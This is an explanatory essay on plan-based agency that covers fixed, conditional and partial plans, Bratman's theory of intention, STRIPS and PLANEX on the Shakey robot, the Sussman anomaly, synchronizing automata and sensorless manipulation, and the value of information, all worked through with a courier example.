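# Plan-based agency: must effective plans respond to circumstances?

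## What is a plan, and what is it to act on one?

In plan-based agency, an agent (a person, a robot or a piece of software) pursues a goal by settling on a course of action in advance, which then guides what the agent does and what it thinks about next. Researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics write programs that search for actions leading to a goal. Philosophers of action ask what it is to intend something for tomorrow or next year, and decision theorists study the choice among courses of action that someone has already worked out. They all ask how much of a plan's success comes from what its maker settled in advance, and how much from the agent's response to circumstances while carrying it out.

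### A courier and two bridges

A courier leaves a depot on the west bank of a river with a parcel for an address on the east bank. The north bridge is on the shorter route, but the city sometimes closes it for repairs, and the courier usually finds out only by driving up to it. The south bridge is farther away and always open.

*Planning Algorithms* (LaValle, 2006), a textbook that spans robotics, control theory and AI, provides terms for describing such cases. A state is one of the situations that could arise. In this case, it includes where the courier and the parcel are and whether the north bridge is open. Actions, such as driving to a bridge, crossing it or handing over the parcel, change the state. The goal is a state or a set of states, here every state in which the parcel has reached the address, by whatever route. An observation is what the agent learns about the state through its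 senses or sensors, which is often incomplete. When the courier is at the depot, the north bridge may already be closed without her knowing it. She has to act on the information she has gathered so far, which LaValle calls an information state.

A fixed plan is a sequence of actions that the agent carries out whatever it observes on the way, such as "drive to the north bridge, cross, deliver." Engineers call such a plan open-loop. A courier who kept to this plan while the north bridge was closed for repairs would drive into the barrier. "Drive to the south bridge, cross, deliver" is also a fixed plan, but repairs to the north bridge don't affect it.

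A conditional plan has branches. For example, a courier plans to drive to the north bridge and cross if it is open. If it is closed, she will cross at the south bridge instead. Either way, she then makes her delivery. She may take different routes on Monday and Tuesday while following the same plan, so LaValle (2020), in *A Plan and Its Execution*, distinguishes the definition of a plan from any particular run of it.

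A policy goes further and gives an action for every situation the agent may be in. The courier's policy fits in a small table.

| Where the courier is | North bridge not yet checked | North bridge known to be open | North bridge known to be closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | Drive to north bridge | Drive to north bridge | Drive to south bridge |
| North bridge, west end | Cannot arise | Cross | Drive to south bridge |
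| South bridge, west end | Cross | Cross | Cross |
| East bank | Deliver | Deliver | Deliver |

The table covers eleven situations, and the conditional plan provides for only six. The other five include a radio report of the closure before the courier has left the depot, and a missed turning that brings her to the south bridge before she has checked the north one. Mathematically, a policy is a function π from the set X of states (or of information states, as in the table) to the set U of actions. If the time matters, the function can take the stage of the journey as a second input, so that it can assign one action to a place early in the morning and a different action to the same place just before a deadline.

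According to *Defining a plan*, other authors have used several names for a function that assigns an action to every situation: feedback policy, feedback control law, reactive plan and conditional plan. "Conditional plan" is better kept for the narrower sense of a plan with specified branches, because anyone can write two branches quickly, whereas working out an action for every situation may be more than anyone could do.

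A partial plan settles some matters and leaves the rest for later. The courier may decide at eight o'clock to deliver the parcel before noon by the north bridge, without yet deciding which streets to take or where to park. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, distinguish two kinds of gap. A plan can leave a stretch of time unfilled, as when someone has arranged the morning and the late afternoon but nothing in between. It can also fix an end and leave the means open, as when someone decides to pick up a book at the bookstore but not which route to take or which credit card to use. The second kind matters more in what follows, because the agent still has to work out the means.

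### Recipes and states of mind

Pollack (1986), in *A Model of Plan Inference That Distinguishes Between the Beliefs of Actors and Observers*, separates two senses of the word "plan". Pollack took the distinction from the philosopher Michael Bratman and used it in a program that answered questions about computer mail. On what Pollack calls the data-structure view, a plan is an abstract arrangement of actions that achieves a result when someone performs it in the right circumstances. If the dispatcher types out the conditional plan and pins it to the depot wall for everyone to read, it is a plan in this sense even if nobody ever drives it. On the mental-phenomenon view, a plan is a set of beliefs and intentions, so there is no plan until somebody has one.

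On Pollack's definition, an agent has a plan to do something by means of certain acts if it has certain beliefs and intentions. It must believe that it can perform each act, that performing them all will amount to doing the thing, and that each act plays a role in this. It must also intend each act, intend the acts together as its way of doing the thing, and intend each to play its role. The beliefs need not be true. In Pollack's example, a caller who wants to know how Kathy is feeling plans to look up the hospital's number, ring, and ask for her room. The call will fail because the hospital has already sent Kathy home, but the caller still has a plan, and a helpful listener must recognize it in order to correct it. Similarly, a courier who plans to cross the north bridge because she wrongly believes it is open this morning has a plan, though a bad one.

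An agent can have a plan even when most of the recipe is missing. *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) extended Pollack's definition to such cases. In one of its examples, a woman buys an unassembled bicycle, and all she knows about building it is that the box contains instructions. On Grosz and Kraus's account, she can already have a partial plan to build it.

The distinction matters because whether a plan would work depends on the recipe and the world, but whether an agent is acting on a plan depends on what is going on in the agent. Checking that the agent's movements match some recipe can't settle the second question.

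### What prior plans do

Much of this work in AI drew on the theory in Bratman's (1987) book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*. Philosophers had been tempted to treat an intention as just a suitable pair of desire and belief. On this view, a woman's intention to hail a cab by raising her arm is just her desire for a cab and her belief that raising her arm will bring one. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman (1992) begins instead with intentions for the future and asks why we bother with them and don't "just cross our bridges when we come to them".

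People plan partly because deliberation takes time and effort, and the moment of action often allows little of either. By deciding beforehand, a person can act on careful thought even when she is in a hurry. People also plan because they have to coordinate their own activities over days and weeks, and coordinate them with the activities of others, who need to know what to expect.

Bratman illustrates this with a trip home. He intends to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday evening, so he needs to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport. He also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, which rules out the afternoon limousine before he weighs any options. A cab or a bus after the meeting would fit his plans, so he weighs speed and convenience against cost for those two only, without reconsidering how to spend Sunday as a whole.

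This example involves two demands on plans. The first is consistency, which requires that a person could carry out all her plans together if her beliefs were true. Her existing plans therefore filter out new options that are incompatible with them. The second is means-end coherence, which requires someone who intends an end to settle, in time, on the means she believes necessary for it. Bratman may leave open on Friday how he will get to the airport. But if he still intends to fly when the last cab is about to leave, and has not settled on a way to get there, his plans have become incoherent.

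Bratman and colleagues add that a plan supplies premises for other reasoning. Someone who plans to attend a meeting can usually take it for granted that she will be there. Once the courier has decided on the morning delivery, she can agree to collect another parcel on the east bank at half past twelve, and the customer at the first address can wait in for her. People can coordinate in this way without knowing each other's plans in full. In Grosz and Kraus's main example, two people cook dinner together, one making the appetizer and the other the lasagna. Neither needs the details of the other's dish, but they must not both count on using the same pan at the same time.

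An intention can help in these ways only if it normally controls what the person does when the time comes and is somewhat resistant to reconsideration. It can have these features without being an additional reason to act, comparable to a desire. Bratman calls intentions "framework reasons" because they determine which options a person takes seriously. Their authority depends on how well the general habit of planning serves her rational desires.

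That last claim has drawn criticism. A habit may pay off in general yet give no reason to comply when complying seems pointless, and the philosopher Niko Kolodny has asked whether coherence among one's intentions is more than "psychic tidiness". Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*, concedes that the practical benefits of being a planner do not fully explain why these norms have force in a particular case. He also argues that an agent who meets them satisfies conditions for governing her own life, both at a given moment and over time. A reader who rejects this argument can still accept the account of what plans do in thought, since the dispute is about why anyone ought to be coherent.

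### Acting without a plan

Agents that manage without planning help show what it adds. An agent that only reacts follows rules that link what it observes now to what it does now. A reactive courier might drive toward the river, cross any bridge that is open, and turn south along the bank if a bridge is closed. She would deliver the parcel, and an onlooker could write her rules down as a policy, but she would not have decided anything beforehand and could not tell the customer which bridge she was going to use.

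An agent at the other extreme recalculates the best action at every moment. Bratman and colleagues find this model in decision theory, where an ideal agent with unlimited computing power could work out at each instant which available action has the highest expected utility, meaning the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Real agents cannot do this, because the calculation takes time and the world may change before it is finished, leaving the answer based on outdated assumptions. *Rational decision-making in resource-bounded agents* similarly argues that an agent should select actions indirectly, by selecting plans that prescribe them, and should not aim to find the optimal plan.

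Pengi, a program described in Agre and Chapman's *What are plans for?* (1988), complicates this contrast. It plays a video game in which a penguin kills bees by kicking ice cubes at them. In one position, no cube is in line with the bee. A planning program might construct four steps: walk to a certain cube, kick it so that it stops against another cube and in line with the bee, walk round it, and kick it again. Pengi follows no plan. It chooses each move by reassessing the situation, including what might happen next, so its moves are more than reflexes. Agre and Chapman conclude that an agent can behave in an organized, goal-directed way without a plan, and that any plan it does have is a resource for deciding what to do and does not by itself determine the action.

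*Plans and Situated Actions* makes a related point by contrasting two navigators. The European follows a plan and can readily describe his course. According to this account, the navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, can point to his objective at any moment but cannot describe his course, because he does whatever turns out to be necessary to reach it.

These cases count against the idea that all purposeful action comes from plans. They are much weaker evidence against Bratman, who argued that agents plan because they have limited time and need to coordinate. Deciding what to do takes Pengi little computation, and it has no arrangements with others to keep.

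### Three ways of responding to circumstances

An agent is responsive when what it does depends on what it observes. An agent with a plan can be responsive in several ways, which differ in when the response is determined.

A plan can provide for different circumstances in advance by including branches. For example, a courier may decide at the depot to go south if the north bridge is closed, so when she reaches the bridge she only has to see whether it is open. As Agre and Chapman observe, a planner can write a branch only for an uncertainty that it anticipates and that the agent will be able to detect.

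Adjustment happens while the agent is carrying out a step, and it leaves the plan unchanged. The courier slows down behind a cyclist on the bridge and steers round a pothole. Her plan had no branch for the pothole, but she doesn't need a new one, because the step "cross the bridge" didn't specify how to steer. Ghallab, Nau and colleagues (2025) build their subject on this division in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a textbook on acting and planning. In their account, planning chooses and organizes abstract actions, and the agent must still decide how to perform each one in its context. Nau's (2025) lecture slides for *Acting, Planning, and Learning* give the example of a service robot that has to fetch an object from another room. One step in its plan is "open door". To carry out that step, the robot identifies the type of door, moves close to the knob, grasps it, turns it and pulls,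 monitoring as it goes.

Revision, which engineers call replanning, changes the plan itself once execution has begun. If an accident has blocked the south bridge as well, the courier has no branch left and no way to steer round the problem. She must find a ferry, or ring the customer and deliver tomorrow. Opportunities can prompt revision as much as difficulties can. Agre and Chapman imagine someone heading into the kitchen for a pen. They might find the door shut, or they might notice another pen on a desk before they reach the door. An agent that checks only whether its next step is still possible will miss the second pen.

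Whether a piece of behavior counts as an adjustment or a branch depends on how finely one describes the plan. LaValle notes that a whole plan can serve as a single action inside a larger one. The robot's plan for opening doors may contain branches for knobs and for handles, but opening a door is one step in its plan to fetch the object. The choice between knob and handle is therefore a branch in the door-opening plan and an adjustment in the fetching plan.

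Writers on planning disagree about which kind of response to rely on. LaValle allows that an agent may receive an updated plan during execution but prefers plans designed from the start to take new information into account. In the slides, Nau assumes that nobody can plan everything in advance, and keeps plans abstract and partial until the agent needs more detail. LaValle's preference requires almost no extra planning for the courier, who has two bridges and one thing to find out, but it requires much more as the number of things that might go wrong grows.

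### Language-model agents and the word "consequentialism"

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a command line. It acts, receives the result as more text, and acts again.

"Consequentialism" has three uses in discussions of planning. Moral consequentialism is the view that the rightness of acts depends only on how good their consequences are. Consequentialism about choice is the principle in decision theory that a choice at any point should depend only on the consequences still available from there. Writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, often use the word for outcome-directed search, which means selecting outputs because they lead to a given outcome. The first two are doctrines that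 a person can accept or reject, while outcome-directed search is a process that a system can carry out.

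## How does a plan reach its goal?

A plan reaches its goal through steps that each bring about a condition that a later step or the goal itself needs. The condition has to last until it is needed. Most steps therefore contribute to the goal only indirectly. A courier delivering a parcel, for example, drives to the north bridge because she has to be there to cross it, and she crosses it because the address is on the other side.

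AI researchers formalized this idea as classical planning. A program has all the relevant facts about the world and searches for actions that lead from the present situation to the goal. This model treats plans only as recipes and leaves out what an agent believes or intends.

### What an action needs and what it changes

The usual way of describing actions comes from STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver. Nilsson and Fikes's technical note *STRIPS* (1970) described the design before they had finished the program, and Fikes and Nilsson's published paper *STRIPS* (1971) followed. The program made plans for Shakey, a mobile robot that the institute's researchers worked on from 1966 to 1972, according to their report *Shakey the Robot*. Shakey had wheels, a television camera and a bar for pushing boxes, and a computer controlled it by radio.

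STRIPS represents a situation as a list of facts and an action by three further lists. The preconditions are the facts that must hold before the agent can perform the action. The add list contains the facts that the action makes true, and the delete list contains those it makes false. For example, to cross the north bridge, the courier must be at its west end and the bridge must be open. Crossing adds the fact that she is on the east bank and deletes the fact that she is at the west end. In symbols, if s is the set of facts that hold before action a, the set that holds afterward is

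s′ = (s − delete(a)) ∪ add(a).

Any fact on neither list stays as it was. This convention was a response to the frame problem, the difficulty of specifying what an action leaves unchanged without listing all of it. An earlier program by Green needed explicit statements of what stayed the same, such as that objects keep their positions when the robot moves. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) used about 160 statements to describe Shakey's surroundings of seven rooms, eight doors and several boxes. Going through a door changes only a few of these statements.

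### Working backward from the goal

In one of Fikes and colleagues' examples, Shakey is in room 1, a box is in room 2, and a door connects the two rooms. The goal is to have a box in room 1. STRIPS searches for an action that would add the missing fact and finds "push the box through the door into room 1". Shakey has to be in the same room as the box to do this, so getting there becomes a new goal, which "go through the door into room 2" would achieve. Shakey can do this immediately, so the plan is to go through the door and then push the box back through it.

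A program can calculate what must hold before each step. If G is the set of facts it wants to hold after action a, then before a it needs

preconditions(a) ∪ (G − add(a)),

provided that a deletes nothing in G. The program repeats the calculation, one action further back each time, until it arrives at a set of facts that already hold.

Planners often work backward because an agent can usually do many things at the start, few of which are relevant to the goal. The number of combinations a program may have to examine grows as bⁿ, where n is the number of successive choices and b is the number of options at each. Ten choices with four options each give about a million combinations, compared with about a thousand when each has two options.

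A causal link connects the two steps of Shakey's plan. Going through the door makes it true that Shakey is in room 2, and pushing the box requires that fact. A causal link has three parts: the step that produces a fact, the step that requires it, and the fact itself. The idea comes from NONLIN, a planner by the computer scientist Austin Tate. In *Generating Project Networks*, Tate (1977) guided the program's search with a record of which steps contribute which conditions, and noted that the record would also be valuable for monitoring a plan's execution.

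A link can fail if another step makes the linked fact false before it is needed. Suppose the courier picks up the parcel at the depot counter, puts it down to sign for the van keys, and drives off without it. Picking up the parcel was meant to ensure that she had it at the customer's door, but putting it down undid that. Planning researchers call a step a threat to a link if it would make the linked fact false and the plan allows it to come between the producer and the consumer. A planner can remove the threat by moving the step before the producer or after the consumer. The courier can sign for the keys before she picks up the parcel, but not after the delivery, because she needs the keys to drive there.

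### The Sussman anomaly

Threats matter most when a goal has several parts. The standard example is a problem with three toy blocks, called the Sussman anomaly after the computer scientist Gerald Sussman. Block C is on block A, and block B is beside them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The agent can move only one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it.

Achieving one part of the goal and then the other seems natural, but it forces the agent to undo its own work whichever part it starts with. If it starts with "A on B", it moves C to the table and puts A on B, but then it can't put B on C without first taking A off B. If it starts with "B on C", one move achieves that part, but B is then on C, which is on A, so the agent must take B off C again to reach A. An agent that starts with "A on B" can still finish in five moves by taking A off, putting B on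 C and putting A back.

The shortest solution moves C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. The first move works toward "A on B" by clearing A, the second achieves "B on C", and the third completes "A on B". An agent that finishes one part of the goal before starting the other can't find this plan, because the steps for the two parts alternate.

A planner that uses causal links can find it from the descriptions of the three moves.

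| Move | Needs | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| C from A to the table | C on A; C clear | C on the table; A clear | C on A |
| B from the table to C | B on the table; B clear; C clear | B on C | B on the table; C clear |
| A from the table to B | A on the table; A clear; B clear | A on B | A on the table; B clear |

The planner begins with two dummy steps, a start and an end. The start has no preconditions, and its effects are the facts of the initial situation. The end has the goal as its preconditions and has no effects. The planner can then treat the initial facts like the effects of a real action and the goal like a real action's preconditions.

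Suppose the planner takes up "B on C" first. It adds a step that moves B onto C and links that step to the end. The move requires B to be on the table and both B and C to be clear. All three conditions hold at the start, so the planner links each of them to the start.

Next the planner takes up the goal "A on B" and adds the move of A onto B. Once A is on B, B is no longer clear, which threatens the link requiring B to stay clear from the start until the agent moves it. Nothing can come before the start, so the planner puts the move of A after the move of B.

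Moving A also requires A to be clear, but C is on top of it, so the planner adds a move of C to the table. That move requires C to be clear, and the planner links this precondition to the start, when C is clear. Moving B onto C threatens this link because C would no longer be clear, so the planner puts the move of B after the move of C. It can link all the remaining preconditions to the start, and no other threats arise.

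After the two repairs, the only possible order is C, then B, then A. The planner worked on the two parts of the goal one after the other, as in the failed attempts, but it did not require the agent to carry out the steps in the order the planner found them. This walk-through assumes that the planner picks a suitable move each time. A real program may pick badly, reach a dead end and have to go back.

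### Leaving the order open

In the blocks problem, the threats leave only one possible order, but many plans allow several. Before leaving the depot, the courier has to take the parcel from the shelf and ask the dispatcher for the customer's gate code. Neither step affects the other, so a planner has no reason to decide which comes first.

A partial-order plan consists of steps, constraints on their order, and causal links. It is finished when every precondition has a link and no threats remain. The agent can then carry out the steps in any order the constraints allow. The plan is partial in that it leaves some of the ordering for later, although it already contains every step. Tate's planner represented a house-building task this way, with one list of actions, such as pouring the basement floor and painting, and a separate list of orderings.

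*Systematic Nonlinear Planning* (McAllester and Rosenblatt, 1991) simplified Tate's method and presented an algorithm that is sound (any plan it returns will work), complete (it can find a plan if there is one) and systematic (it never examines the same plan or partial plan twice). The algorithm only has to protect the links it has made and, like Tate's procedure, doesn't have to work out whether a fact would hold in every possible ordering of an unfinished plan.

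Leaving the order of actions open can also shorten the search. A planner that builds a strict sequence backward from the goal has to decide what to work on next and when to do it at once, so at each point it must consider actions for every unmet condition. A partial-order planner can take one condition at a time and consider only the actions that would achieve it. For years, researchers assumed that partial-order planners were better, mostly because of small examples such as the Sussman anomaly.

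Causal links capture only the conditions a step requires. The parts of a plan may also make each other more worthwhile, even when neither requires the other.

### Which facts to check along the way

An agent that knows its plan's causal links can also work out what to check as it acts. Suppose it has moved C to the table and is about to put B on C. The rest of the plan will work only if every fact that an earlier step supplied and a later step still needs is true now. These are the facts on the links that run from before this point to after it: A and B are on the table, and A, B and C are clear.

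The list doesn't include "C is on the table". The first move made that true, but neither the later steps nor the goal depends on it, so the plan would still work if someone slid a book under C. Without the links, an agent could only compare the whole situation with what it had expected, and it might stop because of differences that don't matter.

Fikes built this kind of check into PLANEX, the program that supervised Shakey while it carried out a plan (*Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, 1971). The 1972 paper describes a later version, which stores the plan in a triangle table. Here is the table for the plan to fetch the box, showing only the facts needed later.

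| | True at the start | Made true by going through the door | Made true by pushing the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed to go through the door | Shakey in room 1; door connects the rooms | | |
| Needed to push the box | Box in room 2; door connects the rooms | Shakey in room 2 | |
| Needed for the goal | The object is a box | | Box in room 1 |

Each fact in the table represents a causal link. Its column shows where the fact comes from, and its row shows what requires it. To find what must hold before a step, the program reads that step's row and all the rows below it, but only in the columns for the start and the earlier steps. Fikes and colleagues call this block of the table a kernel. The kernel for pushing the box contains four facts: the box is in room 2, Shakey is in room 2, the door connects the rooms, and the object is a box.

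PLANEX begins with the goal and works back. If the goal row is true, it stops. If not, it checks the kernel for the last step, then the one before, and so on until it finds a kernel that is true. Shakey then performs the corresponding step, and PLANEX checks again from the goal. If Shakey is already in room 2, the program skips the first step. If Shakey fails to get through the door, the first kernel is still true, so Shakey tries again. If somebody has carried the box to a distant room, no kernel is true and PLANEX calls STRIPS to make a new plan. The new plan only has to make one of the kernels true, so that Shakey can rejoin the old plan at that point.

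Fikes illustrates all three responses in a scenario in which Shakey has to push three boxes together. STRIPS makes a six-step plan, but its description of the rooms has the first box in the wrong place, omits a box that is in the way and lists a closed door as open. On the way to the first box, Shakey bumps into the unlisted box, photographs it and adds it to the description. The conditions for the step still hold, so Shakey repeats it by another route. It finds nothing where the first box should be, takes another picture and corrects the box's location. The corrected description shows that the first two boxes are already together, so PLANEX skips the step of pushing them together. Shakey then reaches the closed door. No kernel is true, so STRIPS works out a detour through a third room. After the detour, Shakey and the last box are in position for the final push of the original plan.

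Fikes presents this as an anticipated scenario, so it explains the method but is not evidence of how often the robot recovered from errors. The recovery it describes depends on Shakey finding out what went wrong. The published procedure does not count failures, so if the camera had missed the unknown box, PLANEX would have sent the robot along the same route again.

In the 1972 version, the table can contain variables in place of particular rooms, doors and boxes. If Shakey finds a locked door between the second and third rooms on its route, these variables may let PLANEX reuse the first part of the plan to go through a fourth room instead, without calling STRIPS.

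The links also let STRIPS reuse parts of old plans. In an example from Fikes and colleagues, STRIPS needs only two effects of a seven-step plan, so it removes every step that does not contribute to them, directly or through another step, and keeps the remaining three. The researchers tested such reuse on a series of five problems. Stored plans cut the solving time from nearly ten minutes to under four on the second problem, by only half a minute on the third, and from fourteen minutes to under five on the fourth. STRIPS solved the fifth, which took eleven steps, only with stored plans. The researchers had designed the series to illustrate reuse, so the savings would probably be smaller on unrelated tasks. In *Triangle Tables*, Nilsson (1985) later proposed an extended version of the tables as the basis for a general robot programming language.

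### What the model assumes

In classical planning, a finished plan is certain to reach its goal even if the agent observes nothing on the way. A fixed plan is therefore enough, but only under the model's assumptions.

This kind of planning assumes that every action has fixed, known effects. When the agent puts B on C, for example, B never falls off. The planner also needs a full list of the facts that each action would make false, since otherwise it can't detect threats. This is difficult even in simple surroundings. Nilsson and Fikes point out that a program may infer from the positions of two boxes that they are next to each other. When the robot moves one of them, the program has to delete that conclusion as well as the old position. Nilsson and Fikes dealt with this by storing each inferred fact with the basic facts it depended on.

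The model also assumes a complete and correct description of the initial situation. The simplest planners treat any fact missing from the description as false, so if nobody has recorded a road closure, the planner will send the courier down the closed road. All three surprises in Fikes's scenario come from errors in the initial description. Research on planning under uncertainty drops this assumption, the assumption of fixed effects, or both.

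Finally, only the agent's own actions change the world, and they happen one at a time. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Some New Directions in Robot Problem Solving*, expected that people might one day call such plans "simple", since they are sequences of actions by a single robot with a single goal in unchanging surroundings. But a repair crew may close the north bridge while the courier is driving toward it. PLANEX can respond to such a change, but only after the robot has detected it.

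## Must a plan respond to circumstances in order to succeed?

A fixed plan can succeed in every situation an agent might be in, even if the agent never learns which one it is in. Outside the simplified setting of classical planning, whether a fixed plan is enough depends on how the available actions affect situations the agent can't tell apart, and on what counts as success.

### A plan that works from every starting point

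Imagine a dial with four positions, numbered 0 to 3, inside a closed box with two buttons. Button a moves the dial up one place, or from 3 back to 0. Button b moves the dial from 3 to 0 and otherwise does nothing. Someone has to leave the dial at 0 without seeing it or knowing where it started.

Pressing b, a, a, a, b, a, a, a, b works from every start.

| Start | After b | After a, a, a | After b | After a, a, a | After b |
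|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The first *b* leaves three possible positions, 0, 1 and 2, because it puts a dial that started at 3 in the same position as one that started at 0. Three presses of *a* change these to 3, 0 and 1, and the next *b* merges 3 with 0. After three more presses of *a*, the dial can only be at 3 or 0, and the last *b* leaves only one possible position.

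The dial is a finite automaton, an abstract machine with a limited number of states that moves between them according to its input. The Slovak computer scientist Jan Černý described this one in 1964. An input sequence that leads to the same state from every starting state is called a reset word, and an automaton that has one is called synchronizing. *Synchronizing Automata and the Černý Conjecture* (Volkov, 2008) presents the same machine with the input letters swapped and notes that resetting it takes at least nine steps.

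Someone who can see the dial needs no presses if it starts at 0, three from 1, two from 2 and one from 3, which averages 1.5 if the four starts are equally likely. One look at the start is enough, since only the buttons move the dial. The fixed plan is just as certain to reach the goal but takes six times as many steps on average. If the dial starts at 0, the plan turns it away from 0 and back twice.

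Černý also found that a reset word exists exactly when, for every pair of states, some sequence brings the two together. The condition is necessary because a reset word brings all the states together, including every pair. It is sufficient because the agent can merge two of the remaining possibilities, then two of those still left, until only one remains. A program can check every pair in time roughly proportional to the square of the number of states.

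But the plan may be long. Černý built a version of the dial for every number of states n, and its shortest reset word has (n − 1)² steps, which is 9 for four states and 9,801 for a hundred. The Černý conjecture is that no synchronizing automaton with n states needs more. According to *Synchronizing Automata* (Szykuła, 2026), nobody has proved or refuted it, and the best proven upper limit is about 0.1654n³. Researchers have proved the conjecture for some special cases, including automata that, like the dial, have an input that moves all the states round a single cycle (Volkov, 2025, *List of Results on the Černý Conjecture and Reset Thresholds*).

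Typical automata need far fewer steps. Szykuła reports a result by Chapuy and Perarnau that almost all large automata with n states and two random inputs have a reset word whose length is at most on the order of √n log n. Each input sends every state to a state picked at random, so many pairs of states are sent to the same state, and the number of possible states falls quickly. Actions in the world often don't merge states in this way, so the result doesn't show that fixed plans are usually enough in practice.

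Finding a short plan is harder than finding out whether any plan exists. A natural method is to find the quickest way to merge any two of the remaining possibilities, and repeat until only one is left. On the four-state dial, this method takes ten presses, because after the second merge the dial could be at 0 or 2, which are on opposite sides of the cycle. Volkov reports that finding the shortest reset word is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large automaton.

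### Orienting parts without sensors

Factories can use plans like this because parts often arrive facing different ways and must all face the same way before assembly. In an example from Volkov, a part with a bump on one side travels along a conveyor belt with the bump facing up, down, left or right. A high obstacle beside the belt gives any part a quarter turn. A low obstacle turns the part only if its bump faces down. If the part meets a low obstacle, three high ones, a low one, three high ones and a final low one, its bump ends up facing left, whichever way it faced at the start. The high obstacles act like button a and the low ones like button b, so this is the same nine-step plan.

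Erdmann and Mason (1988), in *An Exploration of Sensorless Manipulation*, dropped a flat object at a random angle into a tray attached to an industrial robot arm. The arm then tilted the tray, so that the object slid into walls, along them and into corners. Each tilt could reduce the number of possible orientations, and for some objects a series of tilts left only one. Erdmann and Mason's program worked out the tilts from a simple model of sliding. They tried the resulting plans on the robot and reported that "sometimes the programs work".

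In *Orienting Polygonal Parts without Sensors*, Goldberg (1993) later proved that a gripper with two parallel jaws can orient any part with a polygonal outline by squeezing it repeatedly and turning between squeezes. He also gave a fast method for finding the shortest sequence of squeezes. With a rectangular part, the first squeeze turns the part until one pair of its sides lies flat against the jaws, but the robot has no sensors to detect which pair. The gripper then opens, turns by 45 degrees and squeezes again, and the part rotates into the same alignment in either case. The part may still end up turned halfway round, because the jaws act on it in the same way in both orientations, so the result holds only up to symmetries of this kind.

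The proof assumes that there is no friction between the jaws and the part, that the part moves slowly, and that both jaws touch it at the same moment. Goldberg concedes that the last condition is almost never met exactly and extends the method to a gripper that first pushes the part with one jaw. In *Computing Fence Designs for Orienting Parts*, Berretty, Goldberg and colleagues proved a similar result for fences along a conveyor belt, which need no gripper. Such methods are attractive because they avoid sensors, which cost money, make errors and have to be coordinated with the machinery.

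*Gaining Information Without Sensors*, a section of LaValle's textbook, explains that an agent can become more certain about its situation without looking at anything, if it knows which actions it has carried out and what they do. Goldberg gives the example of a robot somewhere in an empty square room. If it drives north long enough to reach a wall, and then west long enough to reach another, it must be in the northwest corner.

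In these plans, the agent's actions do not respond to circumstances, since it observes nothing and performs the same sequence for every part. The effect of each action does depend on circumstances, because a low obstacle turns some parts and leaves others alone. One could object that the plans are therefore responsive, and Erdmann and Mason describe the matter in much this way, with mechanical decisions taking the place of inquiries about the environment. But this responsiveness is in the effects of the actions, not in what the agent does. A designer who wants an agent that does not respond to circumstances must find actions whose effects vary in the right way.

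The designer needs actions that lead from two different situations to the same one. Button b and walls do this, but button a always takes different positions to different positions. If all the available actions were like button a, the number of possible positions would never fall, and no fixed plan could bring the dial to 0 from every starting position.

### What the courier gains by checking

Suppose the courier's route takes 20 minutes over the north bridge and 35 over the south bridge, which is always open. The city closes the north bridge on three mornings out of ten, but she can find out whether it is open with a two-minute call to the bridge office before she leaves.

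Driving south every day is the only fixed plan that is sure to arrive, and it takes 35 minutes. If she calls first, she arrives after 22 minutes on seven mornings out of ten and after 37 minutes on the other three. The average is

0.7 × 22 + 0.3 × 37 = 26.5 minutes,

so calling saves her 8.5 minutes a day. It saves nothing that matters if the customer only wants the parcel within 40 minutes, since both plans always meet that deadline. Other deadlines change the comparison again.

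| What the courier wants | Always north | Always south | Call first |
|---|---|---|---|
| To arrive every day, in the shortest average time | Fails on 30% of days | 35 minutes | 26.5 minutes |
| To arrive within 40 minutes | 70% of days | 100% | 100% |
| To arrive within 36 minutes | 70% | 100% | 70% |
| To arrive within 25 minutes | 70% | 0% | 70% |
| To arrive within 40 minutes, if the south bridge is open only when the north one is closed | 70% | 30% | 100% |

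With a limit of 36 minutes, calling makes her worse off than always driving south, because the two minutes on the phone make her late whenever the north bridge is closed. With a limit of 25 minutes, she can find out by calling whether she will fail, but she can't prevent it. The last row is the only case in which she needs to find something out to be sure of success.

Decision theorists call the gain from an observation, before subtracting its cost, the value of information. If t(p, s) is the time plan p takes in situation s, then the value of learning s before choosing a plan is

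min over p of E[t(p, s)] − E[min over p of t(p, s)],

where E is the average over situations, weighted by their probabilities. The first term gives the best single plan for all situations, and the second allows a different plan for each. For the courier, with the requirement that she must arrive, this is 35 − 24.5 = 10.5 minutes. She should be willing to spend up to that long finding out.

The value is never negative, because an agent that learns something can still do what it would have done otherwise. It is zero when one plan is best in every situation. If the city closed the north bridge with probability q, a call would save an average of 15(1 − q) − 2 minutes. The saving falls to zero when q reaches about 0.87, because the courier is then so likely to be sent south that going there at once takes no longer on average than calling first.

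### How many responses, and how much information?

The courier has to distinguish only two situations. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby formulated a general limit, the law of requisite variety, which relates the number of situations an agent faces to the number of responses it needs.

Suppose each setting on a heater raises the temperature of a shed by a fixed amount above the temperature outside, which may be 0, 10, 20 or 30 degrees. With only one setting, the shed can also have any of four temperatures. With two settings, adding 0 and 10 degrees, someone who knows the temperature outside can keep the shed at 10 degrees when it is 0 or 10 outside, and at 30 when it is 20 or 30. With four settings, adding 0, 10, 20 and 30 degrees, they can keep the shed at 30 degrees every day.

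The law assumes that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes, as they do at each heater setting. With R possible responses, the same outcome can then come from at most R disturbances, so D disturbances must lead to at least D/R different outcomes. A fixed plan has only one response, so it leads to a different outcome for each disturbance.

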